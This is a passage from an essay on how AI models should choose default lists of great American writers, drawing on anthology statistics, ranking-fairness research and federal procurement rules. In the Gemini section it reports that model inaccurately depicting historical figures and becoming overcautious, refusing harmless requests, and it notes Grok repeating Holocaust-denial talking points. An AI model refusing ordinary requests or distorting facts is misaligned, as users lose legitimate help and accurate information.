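| 1989 | 179 | 1,228 | 49 (27%) | 104 (58%) |
| 1998 | 224 | 1,185 | 72 (32%) | 100 (45%) |
| 2007 | 282 | 1,248 | 98 (35%) | 115 (41%) |
| 2017 | 294 | 1,149 | 89 (30%) | 130 (44%) |
| 2022 | 288 | 1,025 | 105 (36%) | 112 (39%) |

The number of authors rose 2.2-fold, but pages grew by only 17% and the number of works fell. If the editors had kept the 1979 ratio of authors to pages, the latest edition would have about 154 authors instead of 288. The typical author now has two works in the book, down from five.

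The editors made room mostly by cutting works while keeping their authors. From one edition to the next they kept about 90% of the authors and 80% of the works, and four-fifths of the works they cut were by authors who stayed in the book. Half of all the authors they chose have stayed in every edition since.

The white share of authors fell from 81% to 57%, but white men still gained 28 places, more than the total number of Black women in the latest edition (25). If the book had stayed at 131 authors, the editors would have had to cut the number of white men from 84 to 51 to reach their present share of 39%. By adding so many names, they avoided choosing which 33 to drop.

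Progress for women was uneven. Their share fell between 2007 and 2017, when the editors added 25 men and cut nine women overall. Fredner and Porter calculate that at the average pace so far, women will reach half of the authors around 2065, in an edition with 445 authors. Women's share has already fallen three times, so the date is only a rough indication of how slow the change has been.

The editors have kept 103 authors in every edition. This group has 63 white men, 25 women and 13 Black writers, but no Indigenous or Asian American writers. It includes all ten writers listed earlier as the best except Toni Morrison. A teacher who assigns only familiar names from the 2022 edition can therefore still teach something close to the 1979 canon.

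### Growth and redistribution

Fredner and Porter call the Norton's approach growth, meaning that editors add new authors and keep nearly all the existing ones. They prefer redistribution, in which new authors replace old ones and the total stays the same or shrinks. In the dispute over Dove's anthology, Vendler wanted a small canon and Dove wanted a large, diverse one. Fredner and Porter want a small, diverse canon, which they note hardly anyone has argued for.

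Part of their case is that readers' attention is limited, since most Americans report reading five or fewer books a year. An anthology with 288 authors is less helpful for choosing those few books than one with 131, and anthologies will become even less helpful if they keep adding authors.

They also argue that growth makes a place in the book less valuable. Of all the women and people of colour ever included in the Norton, 83% arrived after the first edition, by which time editors had begun giving each author less space. Fredner and Porter don't accuse the editors of intending this, but they compare it with occupations in which wages fall as more women enter.

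Replacing a writer also makes a stronger claim for the newcomer than adding one does. An editor who adds Zora Neale Hurston without removing anyone hasn't claimed that she is better than any writer already there. Fredner and Porter quote the critic Lillian Robinson, who told feminists in 1983 that they would eventually have to "put up or shut up" about whether a particular woman was good enough to replace some man on the reading list.

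Fredner and Porter's candidates for removal include the poets Whittier, Ammons and Jarrell, the Puritan governor John Winthrop, and the storytellers Hamlin Garland and Joel Chandler Harris. Since 2000, scholars have published 33 articles on Whittier and 92 on Ammons, compared with 360 on Louise Erdrich and 621 on Hurston, whose *Their Eyes Were Watching God* is the fourth most assigned American novel in colleges. These figures are a good reason to give Harris's pages to Hurston, but they wouldn't support every swap. Ammons has more articles than Ida B. Wells (56) or María Amparo Ruiz de Burton (85), whom Fredner and Porter mention as comparable.

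Publishers have a commercial objection. David Damrosch, the founding editor of the Longman anthology, thought a new edition could rarely change more than 10% or 15% of its selections without losing customers. Fredner and Porter also report that Martin Puchner, who edits Norton's anthologies of world and Western literature, ranked editorial decisions "a distant third" in determining the contents, behind surveys of teachers and the cost of permissions. But the American Norton's editors have dropped about a fifth of its works at each revision, more than Damrosch thought safe. Teachers seem to mind less when an anthology drops one of Longfellow's poems than when it drops him entirely.

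A more serious objection is that redistribution gives fewer new writers a chance. In a book of 131 authors, a 36% share would be 48 women, compared with 105 in the present edition. A few pages can matter a great deal to an almost unknown writer. Hershel Parker, one of the Norton's editors, comments in *The Price of Diversity* (2012) that sometimes "one chance is all a work needs". He heard about Elizabeth Stoddard's 1862 story "Lemorne Versus Huell" at a dinner in 1984, when the scholar Lawrence Buell wrote its title in the back of Parker's book. Parker liked the story and put it in the next edition.

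The claim that adding authors to an anthology makes each place in it less valuable also applies better to prestige than to reading. A student who reads a Leslie Marmon Silko story for class gets the same story whether the book has 130 other authors or 290. The additional authors affect Silko's readership only if they make teachers less likely to assign her.

Traditionalists object to growth too. The American Conservative's *Against the Anthology* complains that between the first and eighth editions Walt Whitman was cut from about 70 poems to 30, Thoreau lost about half of his more than 200 pages, and Poe went from 150 pages to 100. It blames politics for the cuts and says the book nearly doubled in length. Fredner and Porter's page counts show an increase of only 20%, which helps explain the cuts, because the editors had to fit in more than twice as many authors. Whitman's admirers and Hurston's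 could both prefer a book with fewer authors, but they would disagree about whom to remove.

Broadview Press, a Canadian publisher, has tried to avoid the choice. Its anthology of American literature consists of printed volumes and a website with over a thousand further pages for the first two periods alone. In the *Preface* (2021), the editors promise that they will never have to remove any author or work, because whatever leaves the printed book moves to the website. They still give Melville more than 140 printed pages and Whitman more than 120.

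Putting works online solves the problem of storage, but readers' time is still limited. The editors expect teachers to assign most of the online works somewhat less often than the printed ones. In the contents list for the concise edition of *The Broadview Anthology of American Literature* (2026), eight of the first eleven entries under Frances Ellen Watkins Harper, a Black poet and novelist, are online only. But the editors also put some canonical works online and some neglected ones in print.

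### The Heath Anthology and the 1990 session

The *Heath Anthology of American Literature*, the Norton's main rival, grew out of an attempt to change how people read the whole field. Paul Lauter of Trinity College in Connecticut led the project, called Reconstructing American Literature. Its slogan was that Frederick Douglass, Mary Wilkins Freeman, Agnes Smedley and Hurston should be "read with" Hawthorne, James, Faulkner and Hemingway. D. C. Heath launched the anthology in December 1989, with work by 109 women, more than twice as many as in the Norton edition of the same year.

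A policy of "read with" makes the list longer. The Heath editors kept the famous writers and added neglected ones. Before the launch, *The Heath Anthology of American Literature Newsletter* printed a warning from Harold Kolb of the University of Virginia that anthologies had doubled in size in thirty years by "addition" rather than by choice. Weixlmann (1988), in *Dealing with the Demands of an Expanding Literary Canon*, had already complained that anthologies "keep getting fatter" while their type and paper shrank.

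In December 1990, editors of three competing anthologies spoke at the Modern Language Association's meeting in Chicago. Parker, for the Norton, said that he and his colleagues had added women and people of colour to each edition and would continue to do so. He said they judged writers mainly on literary merit and didn't add anyone merely to represent a constituency. Lauter said openly that the Heath had a political vision that came from the civil rights and women's movements. He thought students would understand American literature better if they also read writers whom publishers and scholars had ignored, though he didn't claim that the famous white men were unworthy of study.

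Parker acknowledged his commercial interest in the Norton, but he had also learned from Lauter's group and changed his own selections as a result. He complained of a "pervasive leveling" in the Heath, where Douglass hardly seemed a more important writer than Harriet Jacobs. Parker found Jacobs's account of slavery moving but thought it had little literary merit and came out too late to influence events. He argued that Douglass had trained himself as an orator from a schoolbook while still enslaved, and had tested his story on live audiences before writing it down. Many readers would rate Jacobs higher, but Parker was right that equal treatment doesn't show readers which of two writers an editor thinks better.

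He also thought the Heath wasn't diverse enough. He wanted humour, sporting literature, Southern and Midwestern Protestantism, and the conservative voices that had shaped public opinion about unemployment in the 1870s and 1880s. Other teachers asked the publisher for work about teenagers, the elderly, evangelicals and Canadians. D. C. Heath answered that writers whom earlier editors had excluded for their race or gender should come first. That priority is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from "diversity" alone.

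Glen Johnson of the Catholic University of America responded to the speakers by citing page counts. He found that established white male authors had about as much space in the new anthologies as in older ones. The books had become longer, and the extra pages went to women and minority writers, most of whom got only a few pages each.

Lauter replied that counting pages was ahistorical. He cared instead that the editors had related new writers to famous ones by history and theme, and had explained the connections in introductions. Later, the poet Robert Wallace counted lines in the Heath and concluded that its editors considered Charles Olson the major contemporary poet. Lauter answered that the editors had asked a specialist on each poet to pick four or five representative poems, and Olson's were long. Pedro Pietri had 390 lines to Lucille Clifton's 138 because one essential Pietri poem takes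 up 312.

This answers Wallace well, since length and rank are different, but it only partly answers Johnson. An introduction can change how a student reads Jacobs, but a teacher with fourteen weeks still tends to assign the authors with the most pages. Johnson's finding also didn't last for the Norton, as the later cuts to Whitman and Thoreau show.

A list of ten names differs from all these books in two ways. Each writer gets one line, so a model can't include someone but give them less space than the others. And according to the Heath newsletter, every anthology contains more than a single course can use, so a teacher makes a further selection from the editor's. Nobody does that for a default answer, which makes it more like a syllabus than an anthology.

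### The arithmetic of ten places

Suppose a list of ten comes from a field that is 36% women, like the 2022 Norton. If someone picks names at random, the chance of getting no women is about

0.64^10 ≈ 0.012

or roughly 1%. A person who always takes the ten highest-ranked names can get no women every single time. If the ten most prominent writers are all men, the 105 women further down have no effect on the answer.

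A modest difference in average prominence is enough to produce this, because the top of a ranking contains only extreme cases and so exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose prominence follows a bell curve, and the average for women is half a standard deviation below the average for men. A randomly chosen woman would still outrank a randomly chosen man more than a third of the time. But in a field of 288 writers, the top ten would include only 1.5 women on average, and in about one such field in five, there would be none. If the difference were a full standard deviation, the average number of women in the top ten would fall to 0.4.

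The difference in prominence need not reflect the quality of the writing. In the audit of book lists, models named the average male author 1.6 times as often as the average female author, and much of that gap could come from a century of criticism and teaching that favoured men. Norton's 1963 anthology *Eight American Writers* covers Poe, Emerson, Thoreau, Hawthorne, Melville, Whitman, Twain and James, all of them men. Fredner and Porter suggest that even Emily Dickinson may not have fully joined this group until the 1980s.

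For smaller groups, absence from one list is much weaker evidence. The table assumes that someone draws ten different authors at random from the 2022 Norton.

| Group | Authors in the 2022 Norton | Average places in ten | Chance of no places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105 | 3.6 | 1% |
| Black writers | 58 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Indigenous writers | 26 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Latino writers | 12 | 0.4 | 65% |
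| Asian American writers | 7 | 0.2 | 78% |

So a list without women needs an explanation, but most fair random draws would include no Asian American writer. Latino and Asian American writers make up a far smaller share of the Norton than of the present population, but even if the shares matched, a short list drawn at random would often leave out one group or the other. The random draw is only a standard for comparison, showing what to expect when a writer's group has no connection with being picked. It would be a poor way to choose an actual list, because the Norton includes many minor writers.

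### Ways of making room

A model could give more than ten names, but growth again changes proportions slowly. In the example with half a standard deviation between men and women, extending the list from ten names to thirty would raise women's share only from 15% to 18%. The number of women would rise from one or two to five or six, which helps a reader who wants to explore. But the user asked for ten, each name would get less attention, and models make more mistakes in longer lists. It would be better to copy Broadview by giving ten names and offering more. The offer adds very little length, though writers named only in the longer list will have fewer readers than the first ten.

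Reserving places gives a more certain result. A developer could require at least four women in every ten names, and the model would then take the four highest-ranked women and fill the other places in order of rank. Anyone can check whether it has followed the rule. The list loses little quality if the last woman included is nearly as good as the man who misses out, which is likely in a field with dozens of strong candidates.

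The rule becomes awkward once it covers more groups. Indigenous, Latino and Asian American writers would together average 1.5 places in the table, but giving each group one place would use three. Morrison counts towards the totals for both women and Black writers, so a model following several rules would favour people who belong to several groups, whatever they wrote. A minimum can also become a maximum if the model stops adding women after the fourth. And a fixed number works badly for requests it wasn't written for, such as a list of the leading Puritan preachers of New England, who did not include four women.

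Replacing the weakest familiar names is the equivalent of redistribution. Suppose a model's ten most probable names are Twain, Hemingway, Fitzgerald, Faulkner, Steinbeck, Poe, Melville, Hawthorne, Whitman and Dickinson. All ten are among the 103 writers Norton's editors have never dropped, and nine are white men. Nobody seriously disputes that Melville and Dickinson belong on the list, so the question is which of the others has the weakest claim.

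Replacing Steinbeck with Morrison is probably the easiest change. Steinbeck is very widely read, but critics have usually ranked him below Faulkner, while Morrison has the highest critical standing and has influenced many later novelists. The choice between Fitzgerald and Ralph Ellison is closer, because Fitzgerald's reputation depends heavily on *The Great Gatsby* and Ellison's on *Invisible Man*. Replacing Poe with Hurston is the hardest change. Poe greatly influenced detective and horror fiction, but critics have long argued over how well he wrote. Colleges assign one of Hurston's novels more than almost any other, and later Black women writers treat her as a founder. An editor who valued Poe more could drop Hemingway instead.

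With all three changes, the list is Hawthorne, Melville, Whitman, Dickinson, Twain, Faulkner, Hemingway, Hurston, Ellison and Morrison. It includes three women, within the range of three to five suggested earlier, and three Black writers. It keeps seven of the names a newcomer would expect. No group had a fixed number of places, and each change rests on a comparison between two named writers, the kind of argument Lillian Robinson asked for.

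This approach doesn't guarantee any particular result. An editor who always favours the familiar name will end up with the original list, and one who has already decided on the result can always find a white man to call weak. Editors can check an exchange by asking whether they would still make it if both writers were of the same sex and race. Replacing Fitzgerald with Ellison might fail this check, because a tie is no reason to remove someone. In that case the argument for Ellison has to be that he adds something the list lacks, and the editor should admit that this is a judgement about the whole list as well as the two writers.

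### Balance within one answer and across many

The remaining possibility is to give different people different names. Search engine researchers have studied this idea in detail, because the website or job applicant at the top of a page gets most of the attention. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) argue that a ranking system has responsibilities to the items it ranks as well as to its users. Their method finds the most useful rankings that meet a chosen standard for sharing attention fairly.

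A single ranking can't give two equally good items equal attention, since one has to come first, but a system can alternate between them over repeated requests. *What's in a Query* (2025) describes this approach, called amortized fairness, as averaging both attention and relevance over a series of requests. The usual aim is to make each item's total attention proportional to its merit. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) describes a competition in which the organisers sent search systems the same request several times, let them return a different ranking each time, and judged fairness over the whole set. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) gives a method for reaching any achievable division of attention among n items with a mix of at most n rankings.

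For lists of writers, this means that balance can refer to two different things. Let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be the share of women in each of n answers, and let the target be 36%. Answers are balanced within themselves if every one of these shares is close to 36%. They are balanced across users if the average is:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≈ 0.36

Either kind of balance can exist without the other. A model that gave ten men to 64% of users and ten women to the other 36% would have a perfect average, but each list would be all men or all women. A model that gave everyone the same six men and four women would be balanced in every answer, but the other 101 women in the Norton would never appear.

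A user sees only their own answer, not the lists other people receive, so balance within each answer should come first. Balance across answers matters more for the total effect on what people read, and for writers who are good enough for the list but rarely make the top ten.

A model can get a reasonable amount of both. Suppose it always names Hawthorne, Melville, Whitman, Dickinson, Twain, Faulkner and Morrison, then fills the last three places from a pool of twelve: James, Hemingway, Fitzgerald, Stevens, Ellison, James Baldwin, Edith Wharton, Willa Cather, Hurston, Elizabeth Bishop, Flannery O'Connor and Erdrich. If it draws at random, each of the twelve appears in a quarter of answers, and the average list has 3.5 women. One draw in eleven would be all men, leaving only two women on the list. Requiring at least one woman among the three prevents this, so every list has between three and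 five women.

This works because critics don't agree on how to rank these twelve, so rotating them doesn't leave out anyone who is clearly better. It would be wrong to rotate Melville with a writer whom few critics admire. The method also has practical drawbacks. Two classmates who compare their lists may wonder why they differ, and a researcher has to collect many answers before drawing conclusions about the model. Developers would also need to build the random choice into the software, since models asked to choose at random tend to repeat the same choice.

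Fairness to the people on the list is a weaker argument here than it is for job applicants. Most of the nineteen writers are dead and gain nothing from exposure. Readers benefit, because between them they hear of nineteen writers instead of ten. A request for ten contemporary novelists is different, because a place on the list can affect a living writer's sales, and always naming the same ten would take sales from others who are just as good.

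Rotation also moves part of the decision to whoever chooses the pool. Erdrich, who is Ojibwe, now reaches a quarter of users, whereas a fixed list would probably never have included her. But the pool has no Latino or Asian American writer, so repeated requests would not produce one unless someone added a name such as Sandra Cisneros or Maxine Hong Kingston.

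## Correcting the skew without misleading the reader

A developer who swaps or rotates names is deliberately changing the model's answers. A well-known attempt at such a change failed publicly in February 2024, when Google's Gemini assistant drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. A developer could make the same mistake with lists.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google used an image model called Imagen 2 to add pictures of people to Gemini. About three weeks later, many people were outraged by images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google soon paused the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke".

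Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the problem the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want everyone to have the same ethnicity. He said the tuning made no allowance for requests that clearly should not produce a range, and that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

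The reasoning about football players is sound, because real players include people of every ethnicity and a picture of any of them can be accurate. But the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence were all white men. Google had applied a rule for requests that leave race and sex open to requests that don't. Gemini first needed to check whether the user's words or the facts had already determined them. Raghavan accepted this, writing that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

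Some requests give the model a limited choice. Suppose a user asks for five American novelists who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the twentieth century. Eight people qualify: Sinclair Lewis, Pearl Buck, William Faulkner, Ernest Hemingway, John Steinbeck, Saul Bellow, Isaac Bashevis Singer and Toni Morrison. The model can choose five that include both women, but it can't include a third woman without giving a false answer.

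Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice in a list than in a picture. Anyone can see that a portrait of George Washington has the wrong face, but if a model added Edith Wharton to a list of Nobel winners, many readers would believe it because she was famous enough to have won.

### Avoiding gender in animal stories

A model can also avoid a sensitive choice without refusing to answer. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal in up to three sentences. The story began "and then the {animal} said, 'I must go to the {setting}.' Upon arriving". The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the setting was a farm, kitchen, river or store. They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three levels of randomness per model, producing 23,800 stories. They used a program to find the pronouns that referred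 to the animal and checked its results against 200 hand-labelled stories.

The animal was male in 9,673 stories and female in 513, and more than half of those 513 were about cats. In the rest it had no gender, because the model wrote "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had earlier given nearly the same opening to 1,327 people, which allows a comparison. The last column of the table leaves out the animals without a gender.

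| Who wrote the stories | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

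Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to counter known gender bias, and argue that this language has made the bias worse. They are guessing at the developers' motive, since outsiders can only "poke at" models that companies keep private, as Walsh told the University of Washington, where all three researchers work.

Avoiding gender doesn't by itself remove female characters. Olmo 3 avoided gender more than any other model, but when it did choose one, it chose female almost as often as people did. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least, and its characters were among the most heavily male.

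The problem was that the models avoided gender more for some animals than for others. People saw only the river version, so the fair comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 89% of cats and 99% of birds had no gender, compared with 53% and 64% in the human stories. Finkley and colleagues identify cats and birds as the animals that people most often made female. The models avoided gender less than people did for dogs (36% versus 43%), and the dogs they did gender were nearly always male.

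A short calculation shows how much this matters. People gave the animal a gender in 53.2% of stories and the models did so in 34.4% of river stories. If the models had avoided both genders equally, the share of river stories with a female animal would have been

13.4% × 34.4 / 53.2 ≈ 8.7%

The actual share was 2.8%. The human figures come from volunteers among the magazine's readers, who may think about gender more than most people, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

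A developer could try to make a model neutral about writers by telling it to ignore their sex and race. The model would then keep returning its ten most probable names, nine of which were white men in the earlier example. The model could instead decline to call any writer great, but then the user would get no list.

Finkley and colleagues want developers to spread genders more evenly across characters. This works well in fiction because no fact determines whether an invented bear is female. But writers are real people with reputations, so evening out the genders in a list of them can mislead the reader.

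### Federal rules on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures became part of the case for a federal policy when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. The order does not name Google, but it cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Raghavan also blamed deliberate tuning for the errors, but he still wanted a range of people in answers to open requests. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI and does not distinguish between open and closed requests.

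Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model is a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

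These rules cover only what the government buys, but they could still affect products offered to the public because the government is one of the largest potential customers for AI. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) argues that the government's choices will shape how much the market values accuracy and neutrality.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to include the principles in all new contracts for language models, and to add them to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must provide their acceptable use rules, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the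 principles. Agencies can also request more, such as the system prompt or bias test results. The guidance encourages but doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems, and it has looser requirements for free open-source models. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has since adopted milder wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions objectively, but the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking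 will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Military buyers have stricter instructions. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates.

Supporters consider the order mild. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, says in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires companies to disclose deliberate steering. The order's text largely supports this reading, because vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

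Critics doubt that officials will apply the rules evenly. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, calls neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) makes a similar argument, and the digital rights group EFF calls the order censorship. R Street, a think tank that supports the administration's broader AI plan, also worries about overreach.

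Contractors have a more practical complaint. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), a business coalition told the GSA that firms that only operate or resell other companies' models can't guarantee the models' neutrality. The final clause addressed part of this criticism. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change, and that CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries calls the result "a better balance" but still thinks an official could use the wording to pressure a vendor.

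In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the goal of unbiased models but finds the enforcement too weak. Vendors test their own products, and most of the big developers already had contracts, which agencies need to revise only where practicable. Her main example is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The government has expanded its use of Grok even though it has repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points and claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa. If a model with that record can pass as neutral, the critics are right to worry about who decides what counts as ideological.

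It is unclear how the rules apply to a list of writers, because the order doesn't define "ideological". A developer who trains a model to choose Morrison over Steinbeck because critics rate her more highly is making a literary judgement. If the developer did it to meet a quota, an official could call it manipulation of representation, and the developer's best defence would be that users can see the rule. But a model that names nine white men because of its training text complies with the neutrality principle, since nobody built in that result on purpose. The order is therefore stricter about deliberate corrections than about skew inherited from training text.

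The requirement to disclose is still a good one, because readers are entitled to know when a developer has skewed a model's answers, whatever the direction. The exception for judgements that users can easily find out about also gives developers a reason to explain their choices.

### What a correction may change

An answer misleads people if it leaves them believing something false. A list of writers can include factual claims, such as that each person wrote certain books, won a certain prize, ranks above someone else or influenced later authors. Correcting the skew must not change any of these claims. But when forty writers meet the standard for a list of ten, a model can correct the skew by choosing which ten to include, because that choice makes no false claim about anyone.

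This limit can be written as a rule. For a request x, let T(x) be the set of true answers. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y before the correction, and q(y | x) the probability afterwards. An honest correction satisfies

q(y | x) ≤ p(y | x) for every y outside T(x)

The developer can move probability from one true answer to another but must not make any false answer more likely. Google's tuning broke this rule by making false pictures of the Founding Fathers more likely. For a closed question, such as who the first ten presidents were, T(x) contains only one list, so the developer has no other true answer to move probability to.

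Zora Neale Hurston is an example of how the rule applies to facts. *Their Eyes Were Watching God* was published in 1937, was out of print for long periods, and found a large readership only in the 1970s, after Alice Walker and other writers and scholars championed it. A model can include Hurston on the list because critics now admire the novel, but it must not claim that American readers have loved it since 1937, even if that would strengthen the case for including her.

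Rankings by a measurable standard are also fixed. If a user asks for writers in order of how many scholarly articles have discussed them since 2000, the model has to follow the counts. It may recommend reading Wells before Ammons, but it can't rank her above him here, because scholars have written more articles about him. The model has more freedom when a user asks it to rank writers by greatness, because critics disagree about the order, but it still shouldn't present its own order as the critics' view.

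Claims about influence are the easiest to inflate because they are vague. Hurston clearly influenced Walker and other Black women who wrote after the revival of her work. She didn't change American prose in the 1930s the way Hemingway did, since few writers copying him then had read her. If a model can't identify whom a writer influenced, it should give another reason for including the writer, such as the quality of the books.

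A list can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Someone who sees ten names under the heading "Great American writers" may assume that most critics would choose those ten. If the developer picked three of them partly to widen the range, that assumption is wrong, and the user can't tell. Labeling the list as chosen partly for range solves this problem, because the list is no longer presented as the critics' consensus. The musical *Hamilton* casts Black and Latino actors as the Founding Fathers without misleading anyone, because the audience knows it isn't watching a documentary, but people who asked Gemini for a historical picture weren't told that the result might not be historically accurate.

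Developers shouldn't correct a skew with a rule that works only if readers don't know about it. They can test a rule by imagining it printed above the list. "We chose writers from several periods and traditions" would bother few readers. "We reserved four places for women" would bother some, but they could then ask for a different list.

### How anthologies disclose their choices

Anthology editors usually explain their selection rule in a preface or introduction. Francis Turner Palgrave explained his in one sentence, limiting *The Golden Treasury* (1861) to the best original lyric poems in English by writers no longer living. Readers who looked for Tennyson knew that he was left out because he was still alive, and that Palgrave might well admire him.

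W.B. Yeats gave more contentious reasons in *The Oxford Book of Modern Verse* (1936). He left out Wilfred Owen and other poets of the First World War, explaining that "passive suffering is not a theme for poetry". He also admitted that he had too little Kipling and Pound because their poems cost too much. Because he stated his reasons, critics have been able to attack his case for omitting the war poets ever since, and readers can tell that he limited Kipling because of the fees and not out of dislike.

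An editor can state a corrective aim openly. In the preface to *The Book of American Negro Poetry* (1922), James Weldon Johnson argued that nothing would do more to change white Americans' attitudes than proof of Black literary achievement. Readers could see from the title which poets the book covered, so they wouldn't mistake it for a survey of all American poetry.

A headnote, the short introduction before each author's work in an anthology, can prevent a false impression of an author that the selection alone would give. It typically covers the author's life, main works and reputation. For example, students who see many pages of Emily Dickinson might assume she was famous in her lifetime. They can learn from the headnote that only about ten of her nearly 1,800 poems appeared in print while she was alive.

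A model can write a one-sentence introduction before the names and a headnote of a few words after each name, such as "*Invisible Man*, his only novel published in his lifetime" for Ralph Ellison. Ten of these notes add about a hundred words, so they suit a student better than someone who needs names for a quiz.

### Three versions of the answer

The simplest answer to "Name ten great American writers" has no selection basis:

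> Nathaniel Hawthorne, Walt Whitman, Herman Melville, Emily Dickinson, Mark Twain, Zora Neale Hurston, William Faulkner, Ernest Hemingway, Ralph Ellison, Toni Morrison

This is quick to read and does what the user asked, but some readers will take the order as a ranking and conclude that Hawthorne is the greatest and Morrison the least. Others will assume these are the standard ten, though Hurston and Ellison are missing from many lists.

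The second version has the same names after a one-sentence basis:

> These ten writers, in order of birth, stand high with critics and cover a range of periods and traditions, but Poe, Wharton or Fitzgerald would also fit.
>
> Nathaniel Hawthorne, Walt Whitman, Herman Melville, Emily Dickinson, Mark Twain, Zora Neale Hurston, William Faulkner, Ernest Hemingway, Ralph Ellison, Toni Morrison

The sentence takes about seven seconds to read. It prevents both misunderstandings, and the three extra names show how close the choice was. It also gives the user something to respond to, for example by saying "forget the range, I want the most famous". But if the developer had reserved places for women, "a range" would be too vague, and the sentence would have to mention the rule.

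The third version splits the ten places between two labelled lists:

> **Most widely known:** Mark Twain, Edgar Allan Poe, Ernest Hemingway, F. Scott Fitzgerald, John Steinbeck
>
> **Especially admired by critics:** Herman Melville, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, William Faulkner, Toni Morrison

This makes the difference between fame and critical standing clear, which helps a user who hadn't thought about it. But Twain belongs on both lists, and a reader could wrongly infer that critics don't think much of him. Five places per list also leave little room for range, so Hurston and Ellison drop out. Giving ten names under each heading would bring them back, but the answer would be twice as long as the user wanted.

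Labels matter too. If a developer labeled the groups "The traditional canon" and "Diverse voices" and put Morrison, Hurston and Ellison in the second, readers would think these three were chosen for who they are rather than for their books. That impression would be unfair to all three and plainly false in Morrison's case, since few American novelists of any background have a higher critical reputation.

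The second version is the best default. The first is better when users have already stated their criterion, want only names, or are feeding the answer into other software. The third suits someone still deciding what kind of list they need, such as a teacher comparing options for a course.

A selection basis can easily turn into a lecture. The sentence "It is important to remember that the literary canon has historically excluded many voices" is true, but it would fit above almost any list of writers and doesn't explain why these ten are here. It also implies that the user needed reminding. Askell and Carlsmith count needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the signs of an overcautious model. A good basis is specific enough to the list that a reader could use it to guess which other writers might qualify. The model should leave out any sentence that doesn't help with that.

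The model should also explain familiar lists as readily as corrected ones. If it explains its choices only when the list includes Hurston or Ellison, users will learn to read the explanation as an apology for those names. For a list of the ten most probable names, it could honestly say, "These are the American writers who appear most often on lists like this."

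## Testing a default answer

After deciding what a good list looks like, a developer still has to test whether the model produces such lists. One answer to "Name ten great American writers" is poor evidence, because a different wording or a second attempt might produce different names. An audit collects many answers, checks them against outside records and scores them.

The most thorough audits of this kind cover scientists. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name physicists. Two later audits share its title and some of its authors. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to name physicists, and Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models to name scholars in six disciplines. Scholars are easier to audit than writers because publication databases list their fields, employers and citations, but most of the methods also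 work for writers.

### Designing the audit

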